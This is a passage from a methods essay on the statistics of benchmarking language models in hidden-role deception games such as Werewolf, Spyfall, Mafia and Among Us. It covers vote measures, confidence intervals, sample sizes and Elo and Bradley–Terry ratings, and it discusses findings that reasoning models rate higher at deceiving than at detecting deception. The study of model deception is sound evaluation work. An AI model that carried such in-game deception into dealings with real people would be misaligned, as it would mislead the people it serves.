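| Villager dies | Werewolf | Villager dies | 1 v 2 | 67% |

Werewolves that succeed on Day 1 begin Day 2 with two of the four votes. If both vote for the same villager, neither werewolf can receive more votes than that villager, and a werewolf mayor can break any tie in their favor, so they can't lose the vote, whatever the villagers believe. GPT-5 was usually in this position, so its second 93% may be due more to this voting advantage than to the villagers still believing its story.

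The other models lost a werewolf on Day 1 much more often. In those games, the remaining werewolf had one vote among three or four on Day 2, and the villagers had just learned who its partner was. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 60% to 44% therefore mixes two kinds of game and doesn't measure how well its deception lasted. Splitting the Day 2 results by the number of werewolves and villagers alive would make the comparison fair, but with about 30 games per model, each group would be tiny. Foaster advises treating the differences as directional.

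Foaster also reports two measures for the village side: how often a village removes a werewolf on Day 1, and how often it votes out its own Seer or Witch. The first measures manipulation success from the village's side. The second, which Foaster calls auto-sabotage, also needs to be compared with chance. With all six players alive, removing one at random would eliminate the Seer or the Witch a third of the time.

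### Who changed whose mind

None of these measures shows which message changed a vote. In some games Foaster asked the villagers, after every message, how willing they were to eliminate a particular player, from 0 to 100%. In the published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays the village and Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the werewolves, one of whom is Nina. These are three villagers' intentions towards her:

| After | Bob | Hugo | Liam |
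|---|---|---|---|
| Eve, the mayor, accuses Nina | 50 → 58 | 60 → 62 | 45 → 55 |
| Both werewolves defend themselves in similar words | about 65, flat | 75 → 73 | 75 → 70 |
| Bob commits to voting for Nina | 65 → 85 | 73 → 85 | 70 → 80 |

Foaster calls Bob's commitment the turning point, but the largest jump in that row is Bob's own, and a speaker becoming surer of its own argument is not persuasion. Excluding Bob's own jump, the message moved the other two by 12 and 10 points, compared with 2 and 10 points for Eve's opening. The commitment seems to have mattered, but less than it first appears from the row.

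Mittal (2026), in *Triadic Werewolf*, collected something similar by having every listener rate each public statement for suspicion, from 0 to 1. The running score is 0.7 times the new rating plus 0.3 times the old score, so a player with a score of 0.2 moves to 0.62 after a rating of 0.8. The game also has two votes each day, and accused players can defend themselves between the two. The number of votes an accused player loses from the first vote to the second would be a simple measure of how persuasive its defence was.

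Frequent questions require extra model calls and can also influence a player's later answers. A model that has just put its suspicion of Nina at 85% may stay close to that number if the answer is in its memory. The program should therefore send each question in a separate call and keep the answer out of the player's memory. It should also sometimes send the same question twice with no message in between, to measure how much the numbers change on their own.

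He and colleagues measured persuasion by the votes players cast in Survivor and Dead Last, two of their games without hidden roles. In Dead Last, players form coalitions to eliminate one another. A language model labelled the speeches that called for a joint vote against a named player. After such a call, 65% of the other players' votes went to the named player, compared with 24% expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player, who left the game 69% of the time.

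The gap between 65% and 24% is too large to be luck, but persuasion probably doesn't explain all of it. A player who senses where the group is heading can call for a vote against someone who was going to be voted out anyway, and would then look influential without changing any votes. The paper found that strong models switch to another player's call when their own loses support, so they do respond to where the votes are going. Counting only the first call against each player helps a little, although somebody else may have made the same call earlier. Asking all players how they intend to vote just before each call would distinguish calls that changed votes from calls that followed them.

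The same paper has some evidence that discussion leads players to vote alike. In Survivor, 78% of ballots named the player who left that round. When the team replayed the same deals without discussion, this fell to 62%. Random voting gives 55%, which is high because the player with the most votes is the one who leaves. Discussion therefore accounts for most of the agreement beyond chance, though this comparison can't show whose words produced it.

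### When everyone votes the same way

The strongest evidence against vote measures comes from Game Arena. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated several of them for their Werewolf games and found almost no difference between the eight models, although the models' overall ratings in the same games clearly differed. Every model had an identification precision (roughly how often votes pick out real opponents) of about 0.65 and a voting success score (roughly how often a player's chosen target is the one who leaves) close to 1.0. The margin and speed of victory also varied little.

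The team's explanation is that capable models agree on a target during the discussion, because a player who votes against the consensus draws attention or gives away private knowledge. A model may correctly suspect one player but vote for the group's target to protect its cover, so its ballot doesn't show what it believed. Game Arena's public, sequential ballots probably make this more common.

Unanimous voting also makes votes received a less useful measure. If all the players follow one accusation, a werewolf receives either nearly every vote or none, so the count adds little to knowing whether it survived and cannot identify werewolves that were nearly voted out.

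He and colleagues found accuracies from 16% to 77% among models that differ far more in ability than Game Arena's eight. The results also depend on which models play together. When one model plays the whole village, a mistaken consensus counts against that model alone. In a game that mixes models, five that vote the same way all get the same score, regardless of which one had the idea. Vote measures are therefore most informative with one model per side, or when the models differ widely, and least informative for ranking similar models in mixed games.

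Secret, simultaneous ballots would recover some of the lost detail, as would privately asking each player who it really suspects before and after the discussion. With Game Arena's rules, a team could also score only the first ballot of each day. The voting order rotates, so every model would sometimes vote before seeing any other votes, although the discussion would already have influenced its choice.

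Another approach is to measure how far the votes spread. Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Multicultural Spyfall*, had six models play 9,000 games in four languages. In Spyfall, everyone except the spy knows a secret place or food, and the spy tries to work it out from the others' questions and answers. One model played the spy and another played the four remaining seats. The team scored each vote by

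vote dispersion = H × (1 − V)

where V is the spy's share of the votes and H is their entropy, which is zero when every vote goes to one player and grows as the votes scatter. Higher scores are meant to be better for the spy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 1.095, and Llama 3.1 8B lowest, at 0.721.

This formula has a serious flaw because it scores a spy higher for scattering the votes than for uniting the other players against an innocent player, even though the second is the better deception. If the five votes split two, one, one and one, with a single vote for the spy, nobody leaves and the score is 1.92 × 0.8 = 1.54. If four players vote for the same innocent player, who votes for another innocent, the spy wins at once but the score is only 0.72 × 1 = 0.72. Counting the votes the spy receives would avoid this problem. Votes also decided only 12% of the games, because most ended when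 the spy guessed the secret, so no ballot measure is a good guide to who wins in this version of Spyfall.

### Games in which players want votes

So far, fewer votes have meant better play, but Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf* adds a Jester, for which more votes are better. The Jester wins only if the players vote it out, and loses if the werewolves kill it or it is still alive at the end. The other nine players are two werewolves, a Doctor and six villagers, and they all lose if the Jester wins.

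In each game, a single model (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 or Llama-3.3-70B) played every role. Over 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. In half of the games, the Jester could read notes that its model had written after earlier games. These notes raised DeepSeek's win rate as Jester from 30% to 70%, but the size of that gain is very uncertain because there were only ten games in each condition.

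GPT-4.1's werewolves voted out the Jester on the first day in 60–70% of games, even though voting out the Jester loses the game. A werewolf knows its partner, so it can be sure that any other suspicious player is either a villager or the Jester. Mittal repeated the games with roles reshuffled every time, to rule out a habit of voting for one particular name. With the Jester's notes switched on, the rate was 93%.

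Mittal concludes that the models react to suspicious behaviour without working out who gains from it. A control experiment supports this. Without the Jester, GPT-4.1's villagers won all 11 games, compared with 35% with it, so the model wasn't simply bad at Werewolf. But the consensus-following that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe would explain the werewolves' votes equally well. Joining the majority is usually the safest thing a werewolf can do, and it is a mistake only when the majority is voting for the Jester. The models may understand the Jester's incentive and still vote with the majority. Asking the werewolves privately, just before the vote, who they think the Jester is would help to tell these explanations apart.

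When a team includes a Jester, the chance level for votes received per round is still 1, but the Jester wants more votes than that and everyone else wants fewer. Averaging a model's score over all its roles would therefore cancel its successes as Jester against its successes as werewolf. Vote accuracy also needs care, because a vote for the Jester can end the game, which makes it worse than an ordinary wrong vote.

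In Survivor-style games, votes in the elimination rounds count against the player who receives them, while votes from the final jury count in the player's favor. In He and colleagues' version, six players vote until three are left, and the three eliminated players choose the winner. If these jurors voted at random, each finalist would receive 3/3 = 1 vote on average. In Agent Island, where five eliminated players choose between two finalists, the average would be 5/2 = 2.5. Adding jury votes to elimination votes would produce a meaningless total, so tournament results should list them separately.

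Jury votes are also limited to players who reach the final. Suppose one model reaches 10 finals in 100 games of He and colleagues' Survivor and averages two jury votes in each, while another reaches 60 and averages 1.2. The first model's average may overstate how persuasive it is to a jury, because it may have reached the final only in games where it had made few enemies. A report should therefore give the number of finals alongside the average, and here the second model reached six times as many.

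## How many games are enough

A tournament win rate is an estimate of the rate a model would reach if it played forever under the same rules against the same opponents. Its accuracy depends mainly on the number of games. In many published tournaments, the likely error is larger than the differences between most of the models' win rates.

### The margin of error of a win rate

If a model wins a share p of n independent games, the standard error of that share is

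SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the observed win rate and the true one. The simplest 95% confidence interval is the observed win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In Game Arena's 500 self-play games under the balanced rules, the villagers won 56.7%, so the standard error is √(0.567 × 0.433/500), or 2.2 points, and the margin of error is 4.3 points. Because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of games, halving the margin takes four times as many games.

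This simple formula fails in small samples. A model that wins four games out of five gets an upper limit of 115%. One that wins all five gets a standard error of zero, as if five games had proved that it never loses. The Wilson interval fixes both problems. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the interval towards 50%, strongly when n is small and hardly at all when n is large.

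| Result | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 wins in 5 games | 45% to 115% | 38% to 96% |
| 5 wins in 5 games | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| 7 wins in 15 games | 21% to 72% | 25% to 70% |
| 58 wins in 60 games | 92% to 101% | 89% to 99% |
| 56.7% of 500 games | 52% to 61% | 52% to 61% |

Qwen2.5-72B won 7 of its 15 games as the spy in Who Is the Spy, the highest spy win rate of the ten models. Hu and colleagues conclude from this that Qwen has a high capacity for deception, but with only 15 games, its true win rate could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

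GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games in Foaster's Werewolf tournament. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 210 games in total, so at ten games per pair, each model played 60. Even so few games are enough to establish GPT-5's first place. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 38 wins in 60, and the confidence interval for its win rate runs from 51% to 74%, well below GPT-5's.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested these methods on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 observations, the simple 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also gave intervals that were too narrow. After five wins in five games, its interval has zero width, like the simple formula's, because redrawing from five wins always produces five wins. The Wilson interval did well, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every win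 rate as equally likely. For four wins in five, the Bayesian interval is 36% to 96%, almost the same as Wilson's.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple formula and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages. Miller is writing about evaluations with many questions, where all the methods give nearly the same answer, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. A team that uses the Wilson interval for every win rate never has to decide whether its sample is large enough for the simple formula.

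No formula corrects for an unrepresentative sample. In *WordPolo* (2026), which tests models on a word-guessing game without hidden roles, one version of Qwen 3 solved 36% of 50 puzzles, with a Wilson interval of 24% to 50%, but then only 18% of 1,500. A model with a true rate of 18% would solve at least 36% of 50 random puzzles about once in 500 attempts. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 and a simple rule-based program also did better on the 50 puzzles than on the 1,500, so the short list was probably easier. Chameleon tournaments that reuse a few word lists and Werewolf tournaments with only one or two opponents run the same risk.

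### Games needed to tell two models apart

Before the first game, a team should decide how small a difference it wants to detect. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that if the difference really exists, the test has an 80% chance of finding it. For two models with true win rates p₁ and p₂ in the same role, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

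games in that role. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power.

| True win rates | Games per model in the role |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 95 |
| 45% and 55% | 389 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

These counts include only the games a model plays in one role. A model that fills one seat in each eight-player game is a werewolf in a quarter of its games, so it needs to play 6,248 games to get 1,562 as a werewolf.

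The formula can be rearranged to give the smallest difference that a tournament of a given size can reliably detect. This table assumes that one win rate is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

| Games per model | Margin on one win rate near 50% | Smallest difference found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±26 points | 53 points |
| 30 | ±17 points | 34 points |
| 50 | ±13 points | 27 points |
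| 96 | ±10 points | 20 points |
| 500 | ±4 points | 9 points |

*WereWolf-Plus* played ten games per configuration, so it could reliably detect only very large differences. *Even More Deception* gave individual Werewolf players selfish or malevolent goals and played 30 games per condition. Thirty games are enough to show that a malevolent Seer sharply reduces the village's chances of winning, but too few to rank moderate effects.

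*MINDGAMES* required at least 50 Mafia games per agent in its competition and uses 96 in its later test against frozen opponents. The 10-point margin for 96 games applies to the overall win rate. With two mafiosi among six players, an agent plays mafia in about 32 of the 96 games and detective in about 16, so the margins for those roles are about 17 and 25 points by the simple formula. The test is useful for spotting a very strong or very weak agent, but it gives little evidence about which of two good agents is the better liar.

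Limits on computing time and money explain many of the small samples. *WOLF* ran 100 Werewolf games on one graphics processor in about 21 hours. At that speed, 95 games would take 20 hours and 1,562 would take two weeks. *Even More Deception* spent $238 on all its games with GPT-5 mini, and a larger model would have cost more.

Miller advises against trying to save money by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, to make results vary less. Doing so changes the behavior being measured and can even make scores more variable. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the question. At zero temperature, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either right every time or wrong every time. This triples the variance that comes from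 the choice of questions.

Replaying the same deals is also a poor use of games. A game program can easily deal new roles and words each time, so it doesn't need the repeated questions that Miller recommends for evaluations with a fixed list. In the earlier Chameleon example, the word list contributed 0.09 to the variance of a result and everything else contributed 0.16. A hundred games, each with a new list, give a standard error of √(0.25/100), or 5 points. Twenty lists played five times each give √(0.09/20 + 0.16/100), or 7.8 points. Reusing a deal does help in mirrored games, where both models play it and its luck cancels out of the comparison.

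### Players and votes from the same game

All these formulas assume independent observations. Separate games are close to independent if the players start each one with no memory of the others, but the outcomes of players in the same game are not independent. When six villagers win together, the log contains six winning players but only one result. Votes also depend on one another, because a single persuasive speech can change five votes.

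The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of observations per game, and ρ is the correlation between two observations from the same game. ρ is 0 if the observations are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations.

Suppose a team measures vote accuracy over 100 games with 12 ballots each, and half of the 1,200 ballots are correct.

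| ρ | Design effect | Independent votes they are worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,200 | ±2.8 points |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 279 | ±5.9 points |
| 1 | 12 | 100 | ±9.8 points |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller reports that on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in ten languages, accounting for the repeated questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large. That implies a correlation of about 0.28. Votes in Werewolf may be more strongly correlated, especially in Game Arena, where players nearly always agree on a target before voting.

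The same correction applies to He and colleagues' Werewolf results, in which GPT-5-mini's villages voted correctly 77% of the time. The 151 votes came from about 27 games, or 5.6 per game. Treating the votes as independent gives a margin of error of about 7 points, and a ρ of 0.3 raises it to about 10.

A team doesn't have to guess ρ, because it can calculate a clustered standard error directly from its data. In Miller's formula, s̄ is the average score over all n observations, and sᵢ and sⱼ are two different observations from the same game:

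clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

The sum covers every such pair in every game, counted in both orders. If votes in the same game tend to be right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

*MafiaScope* (2026), a tool for inspecting models' reasoning during Mafia games, shows how a few games can produce many related observations. To check whether answers were consistent, its developers repeated a question five times at each of nine moments and compared the answers in pairs. This gave ten pairs per moment, or 90 in total, but they came from only 45 answers, and the nine moments came from only five games. The paper points out both kinds of overlap.

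Five games are too few for the clustered formula as well. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals were also too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters was accurate. A simpler precaution is to reduce each game to one number, such as the share of correct votes, and treat the sample size as five.

For complicated scores, the standard method is to bootstrap whole games. Huang and Xiao resampled their Mafia games 2,000 times. When two conditions used the same role assignments, they compared the results within each assignment, which removes luck in the roles. In general, a team should resample the largest unit whose parts affect one another. For mirrored games, that unit is the pair. For Game Arena's poker tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resampled whole 100-hand episodes, because the models had access to earlier hands from the same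 episode.

*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles clustered errors, paired comparisons and corrections for multiple tests, and notes that all the library's methods are decades old.

### Hoodwinked's 18 out of 24

O'Gara reported in 2023 that more advanced models were better killers in *Hoodwinked*, beating less advanced ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. The full grid behind that claim, below, shows the share of games in which the players banished the killer, so lower numbers mean better killers. The models run from least to most advanced, and each cell covers 50 or 100 games.

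| Innocents | Ada killer | Curie killer | GPT-3.5 killer | GPT-4 killer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

Each comparison is between two killers that faced the same innocents. Four killers make six pairs, so four sets of innocents give 24 comparisons. But these comparisons draw on only 16 combinations of killers and innocents, and each combination appears in three comparisons. If GPT-4 killers were lucky against GPT-4 innocents, that luck would affect three comparisons.

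Sorting the comparisons by which models they involve shows where the 18 come from.

| Comparison | More advanced killer did better | Less advanced killer did better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada or Curie against GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Ada against Curie | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All 16 comparisons between the older and newer pairs favor the newer models. Within the pairs, two of eight comparisons favor the more advanced model, one of them by only 4 points (68% against 72%). O'Gara acknowledges that GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on most measures.

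The gap between the two generations is larger than chance would explain. Averaged over the cells, players banished Ada and Curie killers in 57% of games and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 killers in 30%. Each average covers at least 400 games, so the margin of error on the difference is at most about 7 points. Ada and Curie differ by 8.5 points on average and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by less than 2. Neither of these gaps is clearly larger than chance would produce, so the grid doesn't show that killing skill rises steadily with capability.

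The count of 18 also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Twenty-four tosses of a fair coin give at least 18 heads only about 1% of the time. But if one killer is better than another, it will tend to be better against all four sets of innocents, so those four comparisons are closer to one independent comparison. Ranked by their average from best to worst, the killers are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Ada and Curie, and four of the six pairs in that order agree with the order of capability. If capability were unrelated to killing skill, at least four pairs would agree 37.5% of the time (in 9 of the 24 possible orderings). Playing more games would make each cell more precise, but only testing more models could show whether capability generally makes a model a better killer.

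### Comparing many models at once

With eight models there are 28 pairs to compare. If all eight were equally good and a team tested each pair at the usual 5% level, it would find 1.4 false differences on average. The chance of at least one is about 50%. (It would be 76% if the 28 tests were independent, but they share data, as in *Hoodwinked*.)

Luck also tends to inflate the top-ranked model's win rate. Suppose eight identical models each play 100 games and their true win rate is 50%. The best will score about 57% on average and the worst about 43%. Comparing the first- and last-place models means selecting the largest of the 28 pairwise differences, so an ordinary 95% interval for that difference will contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

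The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 28 tests, each difference has to be significant at about the 0.18% level. Keeping 80% power then takes about twice as many games. Separating 40% from 60% takes 189 games per model instead of 95, and separating 50% from 55% takes 3,130 instead of 1,562. Holm's method is slightly less strict but limits the chance of any false positive to the same 5%. It applies the 0.18% level only to the strongest result, divides 5% by 27 for the next, then by 26, and so on, and stops at the first result that fails.

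*Even More Deception* does not correct for multiple tests, on the grounds that it uses "conjunction testing", in which a claim stands only if all of its tests succeed. This reasoning is sound for such claims. Showing that model A is better than each of seven others, for example, takes seven successful tests, which chance is unlikely to produce. But a claim that at least one model is better, or that one effect stands out among many, can rest on one lucky result. A reader who picks out a paper's most striking condition is making this second kind of claim, even if the paper does not.

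A team can avoid much of the problem by naming a few important comparisons before the first game, testing those, and describing everything else as exploratory.

### How the ranking settles as games accumulate

The cycles in Game Arena's Werewolf results (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) give a rough idea of how many games a stable ranking needs. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of 2.048 cycles in samples of 1,000 games and 0.047 in samples of 31,472, so at most about one full-size sample in 21 contained a cycle. Even two cycles is few for eight models, which form 56 groups of three. If coin tosses decided every pair, a quarter of those groups, or 14, would be cycles on average. A thousand games were therefore enough to establish much of the order, but not enough to publish a full ranking.

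The uncertainty in each model's rank is more informative than the absence of cycles, because a ranking without cycles can still be wrong. Even with all 31,472 games, the 95% intervals settled only three of the eight positions, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fifth and GPT-5 mini last. Gemini 3 Flash Preview could be second or third, GPT-5.2 anywhere from second to fourth, and Claude Opus 4.5 third or fourth. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and Grok 4 could each be sixth or seventh.

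Wibowo and colleagues found the same pattern in their 9,000 games of Spyfall. The top two models and the bottom one were clearly separated from all the others in every scenario, but two models in the middle, versions of Qwen and Gemma, changed places in four of the ten scenarios. Each scenario had a tenth of the games, and its intervals were about three times as wide as those for the full set, consistent with the square root in the formula. Overall, Qwen ranked ahead of Gemma in 93% of the redrawn samples, which is suggestive but below the 97.5% that a two-sided test at the 5% level requires.

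The paper also notes that the two models' intervals overlap, but overlap is an unreliable test because two 95% intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the models is statistically clear. It is better to calculate the difference in every redrawn sample and check whether the interval for that difference includes zero.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A team that checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as one model is significantly ahead is more likely to find a false difference. Suppose two models are equally good and the team plans up to 1,000 games. If it tests once at the end, it has a 5% chance of finding a false difference. If it tests after every 100 games and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 19%, because any of the ten tests can produce a false positive. The lead will also look too large, since the team stopped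 when it was unusually large.

The easiest remedy is to fix the number of games in advance. A team that wants to be able to stop early can instead use a stricter significance level at each check. With ten evenly spaced checks, a level of about 1% at each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Stopping because the money runs out or a model becomes unavailable does no harm, as long as the decision doesn't depend on which model is winning.

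Open leaderboards can also rank an entry highly after very few games if entrants decide how much to play. In the *MINDGAMES* competition, the highest-rated entry in Codenames, a word game for two teams, among those with no size limit had played one game and won it. The Wilson interval for one win in one game is 21% to 100%. The organizers required 30 games, so the entry didn't qualify. A minimum like this removes the worst flukes, but it should count only games in the role being ranked, because an agent with 50 Mafia games may have been in the mafia only 17 times.

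### Spending extra games on close pairs

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest playing more games between closely matched models, which a team can do by running the tournament in two stages. Suppose the team wants to detect differences of 5 points among eight models in one role. Giving every model 1,562 games takes 12,496 games in total. The team could instead start with 95 games per model, or 760 in total. If that leaves only two close pairs, it can give those four models 1,562 new games each, which brings the total to 7,008, or 44% fewer games.

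The final comparison of each close pair should use only the new games. The team chose those pairs because their first results were close, so including those results would bias the comparison. Publishing the selection rule in advance also stops the team from adding games to a pair until its favorite model moves ahead.

Extra games between strong models also lower their overall win rates, because they face harder opponents more often. The team should calculate a win rate against each opponent and average those rates with equal weights. Who chooses the games also matters. In the first stage of *MINDGAMES*, agents could raise their ratings by repeatedly beating weak opponents that were always online. The organizers responded by matching entrants mainly with one another in the final.

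Some models score too close together to be worth separating. Telling 50% from 52% takes about 9,800 games per model, and a lead that small might disappear when the prompt is reworded, given how much Costa and Vicente's scores changed when they shortened their prompt. For such pairs, a team can report a tie or a range of possible ranks and use the remaining games to test a second version of the prompt.

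## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings for each role

Averaging a model's win rates over its opponents compares models fairly only if they have all faced the same opponents. This rarely happens in a tournament that stays open for months, because models join at different times and organizers often match them with opponents of similar strength.

On the site Clocktower Radio, language models play Blood on the Clocktower, an eight-player relative of Werewolf in which every role has its own power and dead players can keep talking. One model plays the good side and another the evil side. On 1 May 2026, GPT-5 mini (at its medium setting) had won 59% of its games as good and 38% as evil, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview (at its low setting) had won 58% and 34%. GPT-5 mini did slightly better in both roles, but its rating was 1420 and Gemini's was 1500, because Gemini had faced stronger opponents. The win rates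 and ratings imply that GPT-5 mini's opponents had an average rating of about 1430 and Gemini's about 1530.

### Two ways to calculate a rating

A rating is a single number for a model's strength, on a scale where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, a model with rating R_A beats one with rating R_B with probability

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

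A player has a predicted 50% chance of beating an opponent with the same rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400. Because only the gap between ratings matters, adding 1,000 to every rating would not change any prediction, and the usual starting value of 1500 is a convention.

After each game, the program moves the rating towards the result:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E_A)

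S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of each rating update. A model's rating rises much more after an unexpected win than after an expected one.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a positive strength s and says that A beats B with probability

s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If s = 10^(R/400), this is exactly the Elo formula, so the two systems make the same prediction from the same ratings. They differ in how they find the ratings. Elo goes through the games one at a time. A Bradley–Terry fit takes all the games together and looks for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. At those ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals the number it actually won. (A model that has won every game has no finite rating under this rule, so the software has to add a mild assumption, such as an imaginary draw.)

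Suppose A and B both start at 1500, K is 32, and A wins two games out of three.

| A's results in order | A's Elo | B's Elo | Elo gap | Bradley–Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win, win, loss | 1512 | 1488 | 23 | 120 |
| Win, loss, win | 1515 | 1485 | 29 | 120 |
| Loss, win, win | 1517 | 1483 | 35 | 120 |

In the first row, A gains 16 points for winning the first game, when its chance of winning was 50%, and 14.5 for winning the second, when its chance was 55%. It loses 18.8 points for losing the third, when its chance was 59%. Later wins therefore raise the final rating more than earlier ones. This makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes over time, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the order of its games should not affect its rating.

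A won twice as often as B, so the Bradley–Terry gap is 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points, whatever the order of the games. The Elo gaps are much smaller because three updates are too few to move the ratings that far from their starting value of 1500. Neither estimate is very reliable after three games. The Wilson interval for two wins in three runs from 21% to 94%, so A could be anywhere from about 230 points weaker than B to about 470 points stronger.

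Playing more games doesn't entirely remove Elo's dependence on the order of games. With K at 32, a model's rating keeps fluctuating around its true value with a standard deviation of about 53 points, however long the tournament lasts. A Bradley–Terry fit reaches the same precision after about 43 evenly matched games and becomes more precise with every further game. Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) records a switch from Elo to Bradley–Terry on 4 April, for "similar but more stable ratings". LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a free Python package, calculates Bradley–Terry ratings with confidence intervals.

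### What the roles do to a single rating

A side's built-in advantage converts to rating points by turning the Elo formula round. If a side wins a share p of games between equal players, its edge is

edge = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The majority side won 73.4% of games under Game Arena's standard Werewolf rules, an Elo advantage of 176 points, and 56.7% under the revised rules, an advantage of 47 points.

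An ordinary rating has no term for the majority's advantage, so the models' scores absorb it. Suppose two identical models, A and B, play 40 games on opposite sides, and A plays the majority in 30 of them. Under the standard rules, A should win 61.7% of the games, and a Bradley–Terry fit would rate it 83 points above B. Under the revised rules, this false gap would be 23 points.

An even schedule removes that bias, but Elo ratings still depend on the order of games. Between equal models, Elo predicts that each side wins 50% of games, but the majority side wins 73.4%. A model therefore gains an average of 7.5 points per game on the majority side and loses 7.5 per game as the deceiver. A model that finished its schedule with a run of majority games would be rated too high.

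The usual remedy is to give each model two ratings, D for playing the deceivers and M for playing the majority. When model i's deceivers meet model j's majority, the deceivers win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((M_j − D_i)/400))

The role edge then appears as a difference between the average M and the average D, and no model gains or loses by it. The ratings are less precise, however. With one model per side, each rating uses half the games, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide. A team that only wants an overall ranking can keep one rating per model and add the edge to the majority side's rating before each prediction, as some chess statisticians do for White, but this gives no separate rating for deception.

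If the average M is 176 points above the average D, the rules may favor the majority, or the models may all be better at detecting than at deceiving. Both explanations would produce the same game results, so the results can't be used to tell them apart. A D of 1500 and an M of 1600 therefore don't show that a model detects better than it deceives.

### Deception Elo in Among Us

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used such ratings to make a claim about the direction of AI development. They ran 2,054 games of their text version of Among Us, each with two impostors and five crewmates. They filled these seats at random from 18 models that were popular in April 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The games cost about $2,000, or about a dollar each. If the draw was even, each model was an impostor about 228 times and a crewmate about 571 times.

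Every model starts with a rating of 1500. After a game, the program compares each impostor's rating with the average rating of the five crewmates, then updates the impostor's rating by the Elo rule with K = 32. This rating is the model's Deception Elo. Detection Elo works the same way for crewmates.

Suppose two impostors, rated 1600 and 1450, beat crewmates who average 1520. The 1600-rated impostor had an expected score of 0.61 and gains 12 points, while the 1450-rated one had an expected score of 0.40 and gains 19. The calculation ignores the partner, so the weaker impostor gains 19 points even if the stronger one did all the lying. Assigning partners at random evens this out over many games, since every model gets both good and bad partners.

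The published rating is the average over 1,000 bootstrap samples of the games. Each sample puts the games in a new order, so averaging removes most of the effect of order. But with K = 32, ratings fluctuate enough from game to game to add to the spread between samples, so the published intervals are probably wider than the data require. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same games should give a margin of error of roughly 45 points for each model's impostor rating.

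Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had much higher Deception Elo than the rest. Their Detection Elo was about the same as that of smaller and older models. Plotted against release dates, deception rose and detection did not. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, are comparatively much better at producing deception than at detecting it. (Most of the other models had some reinforcement learning too, from human feedback on their answers. The distinction is whether a model also had it on tasks.)

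### Whether the two ratings can be compared

The paper has a sensible way to compare Deception Elo and Detection Elo, which have no common zero. It plots Deception Elo against Detection Elo and draws a line with a slope of 1 through the point where both ratings are average. A model above the line is further ahead of the average deceiver than of the average detector, and most of the reasoning models are above it. A rule change that helped all impostors equally would shift the line and every point by the same amount, so this finding would still hold.

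But comparing models against the line also assumes that a point of Deception Elo and a point of Detection Elo reflect the same amount of skill, which is doubtful because the teams differ in size. An impostor is half of its team, while a crewmate is a fifth. If a model is 200 points better than average at both deceiving and detecting, and a team is as strong as the average of its members, the model raises its team by 100 points as an impostor but only 40 as a crewmate. The Elo formula treats each player's rating as if it were the whole team's, so the model will settle about 100 points above average in deception and 40 in detection. This places it 60 points above the line, although it is equally good at both.

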